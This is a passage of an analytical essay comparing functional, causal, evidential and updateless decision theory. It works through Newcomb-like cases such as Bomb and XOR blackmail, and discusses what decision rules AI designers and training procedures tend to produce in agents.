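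Heighn's argument is the same as the one in the footnote about Fiona. The father is a copy of one particular player, and the repair is to give each player her own copy. The problem is unfair only if one asks what would have happened to the child if FDT had recommended something else. A causal decision theorist instead sees two people who both exist, have the same two options and would get the same results from them, and one of them chooses badly. So the verdict of unfairness here rests on FDT's own account of what depends on what. That isn't true of the verdict on the mind reader who pays only EDT's followers, since all parties can see that the payment doesn't depend on what people do.

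Other readers doubted that Procreation is consistent. If the father's life was miserable too, he presumably procreated because *his* father followed FDT, and so on back, until some ancestor had no such reason. Schwarz replied that he had said only that the agent has reason to believe her father faced the same choice. He also proposed testing instead which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however people came to face them. He thinks selfish CDT agents generally win on that test, but says he can't prove that this test is the better one.

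### Newcomb's Revenge

The argument resumed in June 2026, when Bentham's Bulldog described a predictor who puts a million dollars in a box for people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares had dismissed a similar case in 2017 because it pays people for what they would do in a different problem. Bentham's Bulldog argued that Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way, since it too ties the money to how someone would decide. In Newcomb's problem, however, the predictor predicts the choice the agent is about to make.

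*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply, calls the new case Newcomb's Revenge and tries to state the rules of fair problems. Predictors may simulate the agent perfectly, but they may respond only to what she does, not to her decision theory. The agent must also know everything about the setup in advance, including which simulations of her might exist. Under these rules, FDT does well even in Newcomb's Revenge. The agent knows that a simulated choice in Newcomb's problem decides whether she gets the million, so she two-boxes in the simulation, takes the extra $1,000 in reality and leaves with $1,001,000. She loses only if the simulated agent wrongly believes it is facing the ordinary Newcomb's problem.

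According to the same reply, if deception is allowed, one can just as easily invent "Newcomb's Apology", in which the million goes to people who would one-box.

| Problem | FDT agent gets | CDT agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge, with a deceived simulation | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology, with a deceived simulation | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

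Each agent gets a total of $1,002,000 across Revenge and Apology, so the two problems cancel out if they are weighted equally. The same is true of problems that reward people directly for following a particular theory. Only the fair problems then affect the ranking, and FDT does best on many of those.

This is a better defense of the restriction than anything in the 2017 paper, because someone who rejects FDT could accept its reason for ignoring unfair problems. Its weak point is that it gives mirror-image problems equal weight, though they may not be equally common. MacAskill's parent has no reason to expect towns that burn CDT's followers to be as common as towns that burn FDT's.

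One commenter on the reply repeated Schwarz's point that each theory can define fairness by its own kind of dependence. Another argued that the new rules make CDT and FDT agree. If an agent can't tell whether she is the real chooser or the simulation, her choice may cause the predictor to fill the box. A CDT agent who cares about the real chooser's winnings therefore has a good causal reason to one-box.

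The reply's author also conceded that FDT's answer to a small Newcomb's problem can change if a much larger Revenge might be going on at the same time. With $1,000 at stake in the first and a billion in the second, the agent should two-box in both. So on this account, what FDT recommends in a problem depends on which other problems the agent might be in and how much weight each gets.

### Fair problems as decision trees

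In the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski says that FDT was vague partly by design, because Yudkowsky and Soares meant the name to cover a family of theories. He offers updateless decision theory (UDT), which chooses a whole policy in advance, as a more definite member of the family. He says UDT is optimal, in a straightforward sense, for single-player extensive-form games.

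A game of this kind is a decision tree in which each branching point is either a chance event or a choice by the player. If the player can't tell two choice points apart, she must do the same thing at both. Each path ends in a payoff. A policy specifies what the player does in every state of information she might be in.

Newcomb's problem counts as fair if the predictor works by simulating the player. She chooses once inside the simulation and once in front of the boxes, without knowing which choice she is making. A chance event reverses the prediction 1% of the time. One-boxing is then a much better policy than two-boxing.

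A tree can't include a payment for following EDT, because its payoffs depend only on choices and chance, not on the player's theory. The case with the copy of Fiona also no longer favors one theory over another. If the tree shows the copy's choice as an outside event, say "left", any player who knows it can press the right-hand button and win. If the tree shows it as another choice by the player, everyone has to differ from herself, so everyone loses. The father in Procreation can be drawn in the same two ways. As an outside event, his choice gives nobody a reason to procreate, and as an earlier choice by the player, it turns the case into Heighn's version.

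The trees define a precise class of problems, and the class wasn't drawn up to exclude particular embarrassing cases. This removes the vagueness that MacAskill complained about, but it doesn't settle whether a prediction counts as one of the agent's own choices. Whoever draws the tree has to decide that. A causal decision theorist would draw the prediction in Newcomb's problem as an outside event, which makes two-boxing the better policy.

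Demski acknowledges that these trees leave out games with several players, and also uncertainty about logic and mathematics, which FDT was largely meant to handle. With several players, a problem can be unfair even if payoffs depend only on acts. For example, one player might cooperate only with blue-eyed people, and another only with people who would cooperate with the first. The second responds purely to behavior, but still ends up favoring people with blue eyes. One proposal is to require the other players to be fair too, responding only to what people would do in fair problems. That makes the definition circular unless the players can be ordered by complexity, and it isn't clear that such an order would keep all the interesting cases.

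### Agent simulates predictor

Two other classes are roughly equivalent to the trees. One consists of programs with access to a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any program will ever stop. The other uses provability logic, in which formulas represent the agent and her surroundings and can refer to what is provable about each other. Neither covers ordinary programs, which have limited time and no oracle.

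"Agent simulates predictor", a problem Wei Dai credits to Gary Drescher, is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has less computing power than the agent. The agent can simulate the predictor, learn its prediction, and take both boxes because it treats the prediction as settled. But the predictor may work out by general reasoning that such an agent will do this, and so leave box B empty. A much simpler agent that always takes only box B gets the million.

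The problem doesn't fit any of the three classes because it depends on a difference in computing power, which all of them leave out. A decision tree records what the player knows and does, but not how long she takes to think. A halting oracle answers hard questions about programs immediately, so a predictor that can use one is no longer weak. Provability logic distinguishes statements that have a proof from those that don't, but it doesn't distinguish short proofs from proofs too long for the predictor to find.

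The problem's fairness seems to depend on how the predictor makes its predictions. If it can read simple agents but may misjudge complicated ones, how an agent reaches her decision affects what she gets, and one could call the problem unfair. But if the predictor has learned what she tends to do by watching a long series of earlier rounds, only her pattern of choices matters, and the problem looks about as fair as Newcomb's.

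Wei Dai, who proposed the original version of UDT, doubts it is right to leave the problem out. He would call a problem fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and he thinks this one captures something about bargaining. In his example, a person and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each gets that many dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. The person knows only that the agent is an excellent predictor, and writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, since anything higher would leave it with nothing, but it would have done better if it had been worse at predicting people.

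## Choosing the standpoint: before or after the evidence, and the design of AI agents

Demski scores a policy from the top of the decision tree, before the player has observed anything. Once she has observed something, the policy with the best average may be a bad one for her. So people who agree on what to score and on which problems are fair can still disagree about which theory does best, because they calculate the score from different points in the tree.

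### Expected utility by the prior

In the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski says that "UDT gets the most utility" means that it gets "the highest expected value with respect to its own prior". He takes the claim about FDT to mean that FDT picks the same acts as UDT, and he mostly doesn't defend it where the two differ. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares left out the criterion of expected value under the prior because they focused on cases where uncertainty about logic makes the prior unclear.

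MacAskill answers with an example. Someone used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but she has now tasted both and prefers hummus. Avocado has the higher expected utility according to her prior, but she should obviously eat the hummus.

Demski replies that the prior is for judging policies, and a policy can assign an action to each possible result of tasting. Suppose an agent's prior gives the avocado sandwich a 70% chance of tasting better, and she scores 1 for eating the sandwich she prefers and 0 for eating the other.

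| Policy | Avocado tastes better (70%) | Hummus tastes better (30%) | Expected score by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always eat avocado | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Always eat hummus | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Eat whichever tasted better | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The best policy by the prior tells her to eat the hummus, so the counterexample fails. To see when the prior gives different advice from her updated beliefs, write π for a policy and x for an observation:

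EU(π) = Σ P(x | π) · E(U | x, π)

In the sandwich case, the probability of each tasting result doesn't depend on her policy, and what she gets after each result depends only on what she eats then. She can therefore maximize each term of the sum separately, and an agent who updates on the evidence and then chooses does the same. This fails if what she is likely to observe depends on her policy. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, for instance, an agent whose policy is to take both boxes will rarely see the larger prize.

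### Bomb

MacAskill's main case against FDT is of this second kind. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of her and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases and left a note saying that the prediction was Right and the bomb is in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her again.

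Under CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100. Under FDT, she should take Left, because if her decision function returned "Left", the simulation would have taken Left too and there would be no bomb.

Suppose the simulated agent sees the bomb and the note, as the real agent does. An agent who sees no bomb takes Left for free under either policy, so the policies differ only in what she does when she sees a bomb.

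| On seeing the bomb | If the predictor is right | If the predictor errs | Expected cost by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | there is no bomb, and she pays nothing | she burns to death | the cost of burning, divided by 10²⁴ |
| Take Right | the bomb is there, and she pays $100 | there is no bomb, and she pays nothing | almost exactly $100 |

Judged by the prior probabilities, taking Left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing about $10²⁶. If she considers death as bad as losing $1 billion, the policy costs her a quadrillionth of a dollar on average. But once she sees the bomb, taking Left will kill her, while taking Right will cost her $100.

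MacAskill says that FDT here violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each option would give her should choose the option with the highest utility. He regards this as one of the most basic constraints on a decision theory. He expects the reply that nobody should be completely certain about an empirical matter, and answers that a similar principle for near certainty would support the same objection.

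Yudkowsky and Soares had already accepted advice of this kind in a blackmail case. A blackmailer's program will publish a secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to the agent, unless she wires $1,000. The blackmailer starts the program only after predicting that she will pay. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of people who would refuse, a refuser loses $900 on average and a payer loses $1,000. The FDT agent therefore refuses, even with the letter in her hand and knowing that the blackmailer has misjudged her. If the error rate were above 0.1%, she would pay. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which she pays, which must be a slip for 0.11%.)

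### What Bomb assumes

Wei Dai points out that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent sees. If it sees no bomb, it takes Left, since Left is then free. A real agent who sees a bomb can infer that the predictor made a mistake. Her choice has no bearing on what the simulation did, because the simulation was in a different situation. UDT then recommends Right, which removes the conflict.

The conflict also depends on the agent's being extraordinarily sure of the error rate. One commenter said that an agent who sees the bomb is more likely to have been misinformed about the predictor than to be seeing one of its rare errors, and so should take Right. Her prior can include that doubt. If she gives a one-in-a-million chance that the predictor tossed a coin, and burning is as bad as losing $1 billion, then the policy of taking Left costs about $500 on average. Taking Right costs at most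 $100, so UDT would recommend Right. This doesn't help FDT in the case as MacAskill states it, where the error rate is given, but an agent with realistic doubts would rarely be advised to take Left.

### How the agent came to be there

Demski accepts the verdict in the stated case. He compares the agent to a gambler who takes a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favor, loses, and complains that the bet now looks foolish. He holds that nobody should state a decision problem without a definite way of putting agents into it, which he calls the construction. One then judges agents by how well they do across everything the construction might lead to. In Bomb, people who would take Left almost never find a bomb there. Without the predictor, Bomb would be a plain choice between burning and losing $100. CDT and EDT treat that as the same problem, whereas FDT treats it as a completely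 different one.

A defender of CDT can object to the comparison with the gambler, who has nothing left to decide once the dice have fallen. The agent in Bomb is more like a gambler who sees a losing roll and can still cancel the bet for $100. She has to decide now whether to cancel, even if she should have wanted to be someone who wouldn't.

The defender can even agree to choose a policy before seeing any evidence. Suppose the agent has her eyes closed, and knows that she isn't the simulation and that the predictor has already acted. If there is a bomb in Left, a policy of taking Right will save her life. If there isn't, the two policies have the same outcome. So CDT favors Right here too. Left did better in the table because the columns divided the cases by whether the predictor is right, which lets the contents of the box vary with her policy. Right would have done better if the columns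 had been "bomb" and "no bomb".

Demski says that his analysis of Bomb needs no exotic account of what would happen if the agent chose otherwise, which is true if she picks her policy before the predictor studies her. If she picks it afterwards, the old disagreement about what would happen under each choice returns. Scoring by the prior therefore favors UDT only if we also assume that the agent chooses her policy before the prediction or that the prediction depends on the policy in FDT's sense.

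### Self-centered values

Wei Dai thinks one version of Bomb is a successful objection to UDT as a theory for human beings. If the simulated agent sees just what the real one sees, an agent looking at the bomb can't tell which she is. A selfish person might then reason that she should take Right. If she is real, taking Left will burn her, and if she is the simulation, her choice makes no difference to her because the simulation ends as soon as she chooses.

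UDT can't take account of this reasoning, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world and doesn't mark any person in them as "me". Under UDT, an agent cares about her copies as much as about herself. A commenter objected that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening her eyes. Dai agreed, but said the selfish person could answer that she had made no such commitment, and he wasn't sure how to reply.

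Dai thinks people plausibly have self-centered values of this sort, and that a decision theory for people should perhaps be able to handle them. He sees no sense in giving such values to an AI, so he thinks UDT is fine for AI systems in this respect. His argument is about how an AI should ideally decide, so it gives less reassurance about a system whose values come from training and may not be the ones its makers intended.

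### The designer's choice

Someone who programs an agent chooses before the agent has observed anything, so the expected utility that matters to her is the one calculated at that point. If she accepts CDT, she is in the same position as the parent who wondered whether to teach her daughter to one-box. As long as the predictor will examine the finished program, CDT itself recommends writing one that one-boxes. For the same reason, it recommends writing a program that takes Left in Bomb. A causal decision theorist can therefore have good reason to build a machine that violates Guaranteed Payoffs.

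This reason no longer applies if the prediction was made before the designer wrote the agent. Under FDT, though, she should still write an agent that one-boxes if the predictor used an accurate model of how she would reason about the design.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect such problems to become common for AI systems. Programs are easier to copy than brains, and their behavior is often easier to predict. Programmers also act on their predictions of what a system will do, which puts the system in something like Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares want an alternative to CDT partly because CDT agents defect against their copies, as Carl did against his twin.

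They want an alternative to EDT because of a case they call XOR blackmail, from earlier work by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. An agent hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor, who knows whether the rumor is true, sends her a letter in exactly two situations: there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or there are termites and she won't pay. An EDT agent who gets the letter pays, since paying would prove that her house has no termites. But whether she has termites doesn't depend on her policy. If the chance of termites is p, agents who pay lose on average $1,000 × (1 − p) more than agents who refuse, and get nothing for it. An EDT designer choosing before any letter arrives should therefore build an agent that refuses, although she would pay if she got the letter herself.

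MacAskill doesn't think that designers should simply program in FDT. He says that the answer to what to code into an AI will be "far messier" than any of the three theories, and will depend much more on particular facts about the world and on the agent's computing power. He is surely right about the engineering, but a designer still needs some standard for choosing among messy procedures, and the obvious candidate is expected utility by her own beliefs at the time of design. MacAskill's global CDT uses that standard too, so he and Demski should want much the same machine where predictors appear after the design is finished, though they would still disagree about predictions that someone has already made.

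### What trained agents learn

Current AI systems mostly learn how to make decisions in training, rather than from a decision rule written by their designers. Training may favor a different theory from the one a designer would choose.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied this for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. In their environments, the reward can depend on the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it picks each action, as well as on the action it takes. One of their examples is a self-driving car. If other drivers learn that a type of car always drives cautiously, they cut it off more often, so caution is a bigger disadvantage as a known policy than on a single day when nobody expects it.

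In their version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing pays 10 or 0 and two-boxing pays 15 or 5. The agent gets the higher amount with probability p, where p is the probability that its policy one-boxes. At any fixed p, two-boxing pays 5 more on average. But a policy's average reward is 5 + 5p, so the best policy is to one-box every time.

Bell and colleagues studied learners that estimate how much reward each action brings and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. They proved that if such a learner's estimates become accurate and its policy settles, the policy it settles on must be "ratifiable", meaning that every action the agent takes is the best available while that policy is in force. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to two-box, so the learner ends up with a reward of 5 when it could have had 10.

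Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, an agent chooses between two cities, and Death predicts the agent's policy and waits in the city where it expects to find the agent. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city with equal probability. A learner that nearly always takes whichever action currently looks best can't settle on that policy.

These results cover simple learners that attach values to actions, so they don't show that reinforcement learning in general produces two-boxers. Bell and colleagues note that learners which attach values to whole policies usually end up with the policy that EDT favors. How the predictor works also matters. If it guesses the agent's actual choice with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomize unpredictably, the problem is an ordinary one for these learners. One-boxing has the higher average reward,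 and they can learn to do it.

Something similar can happen with language models. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected, while a lone defector got 2 and a lone cooperator lost 1. The experimenters sampled answers in groups of 16, scored each against the other 15, and reinforced the ones that beat the group's average.

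Suppose eight answers in a group cooperate and eight defect. The cooperators then average about −0.07 and the defectors about 1.07, so training favors defection, even though each answer would get 1 if all cooperated and 0 if all defected. The scoring compares acts while holding everyone else's act fixed, as CDT does.

After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT is the correct decision theory. The experimenters also used DTBench, a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems. According to Epoch AI, 130 of the questions test a model's attitudes and have no objectively correct answers. On these, 24 of Kimi's answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. The experimenters chose a setting where producing the effect would take few resources, and they don't know how large it would be in the training of commercial models. When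 asked which theory they preferred, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both named FDT 100 times out of 100.

A model that says it prefers FDT may not reason as FDT requires. In an informal test in early 2026, *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, all seven models asked about Newcomb's problem chose one box, and the six that answered the smoking lesion problem chose to smoke. FDT recommends both choices. When the tester cut the million-dollar prize to $1,001, only DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to two boxes. The tester took switching as a sign that a model hadn't been reasoning from principle.

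If the predictor is right 99% of the time, however, one-boxing is now worth $990.99 and two-boxing $1,010.01 under both FDT and EDT. FDT recommends two-boxing unless the predictor's accuracy is above about 99.95%. Grok 4 calculated roughly the same values as DeepSeek but still took one box.
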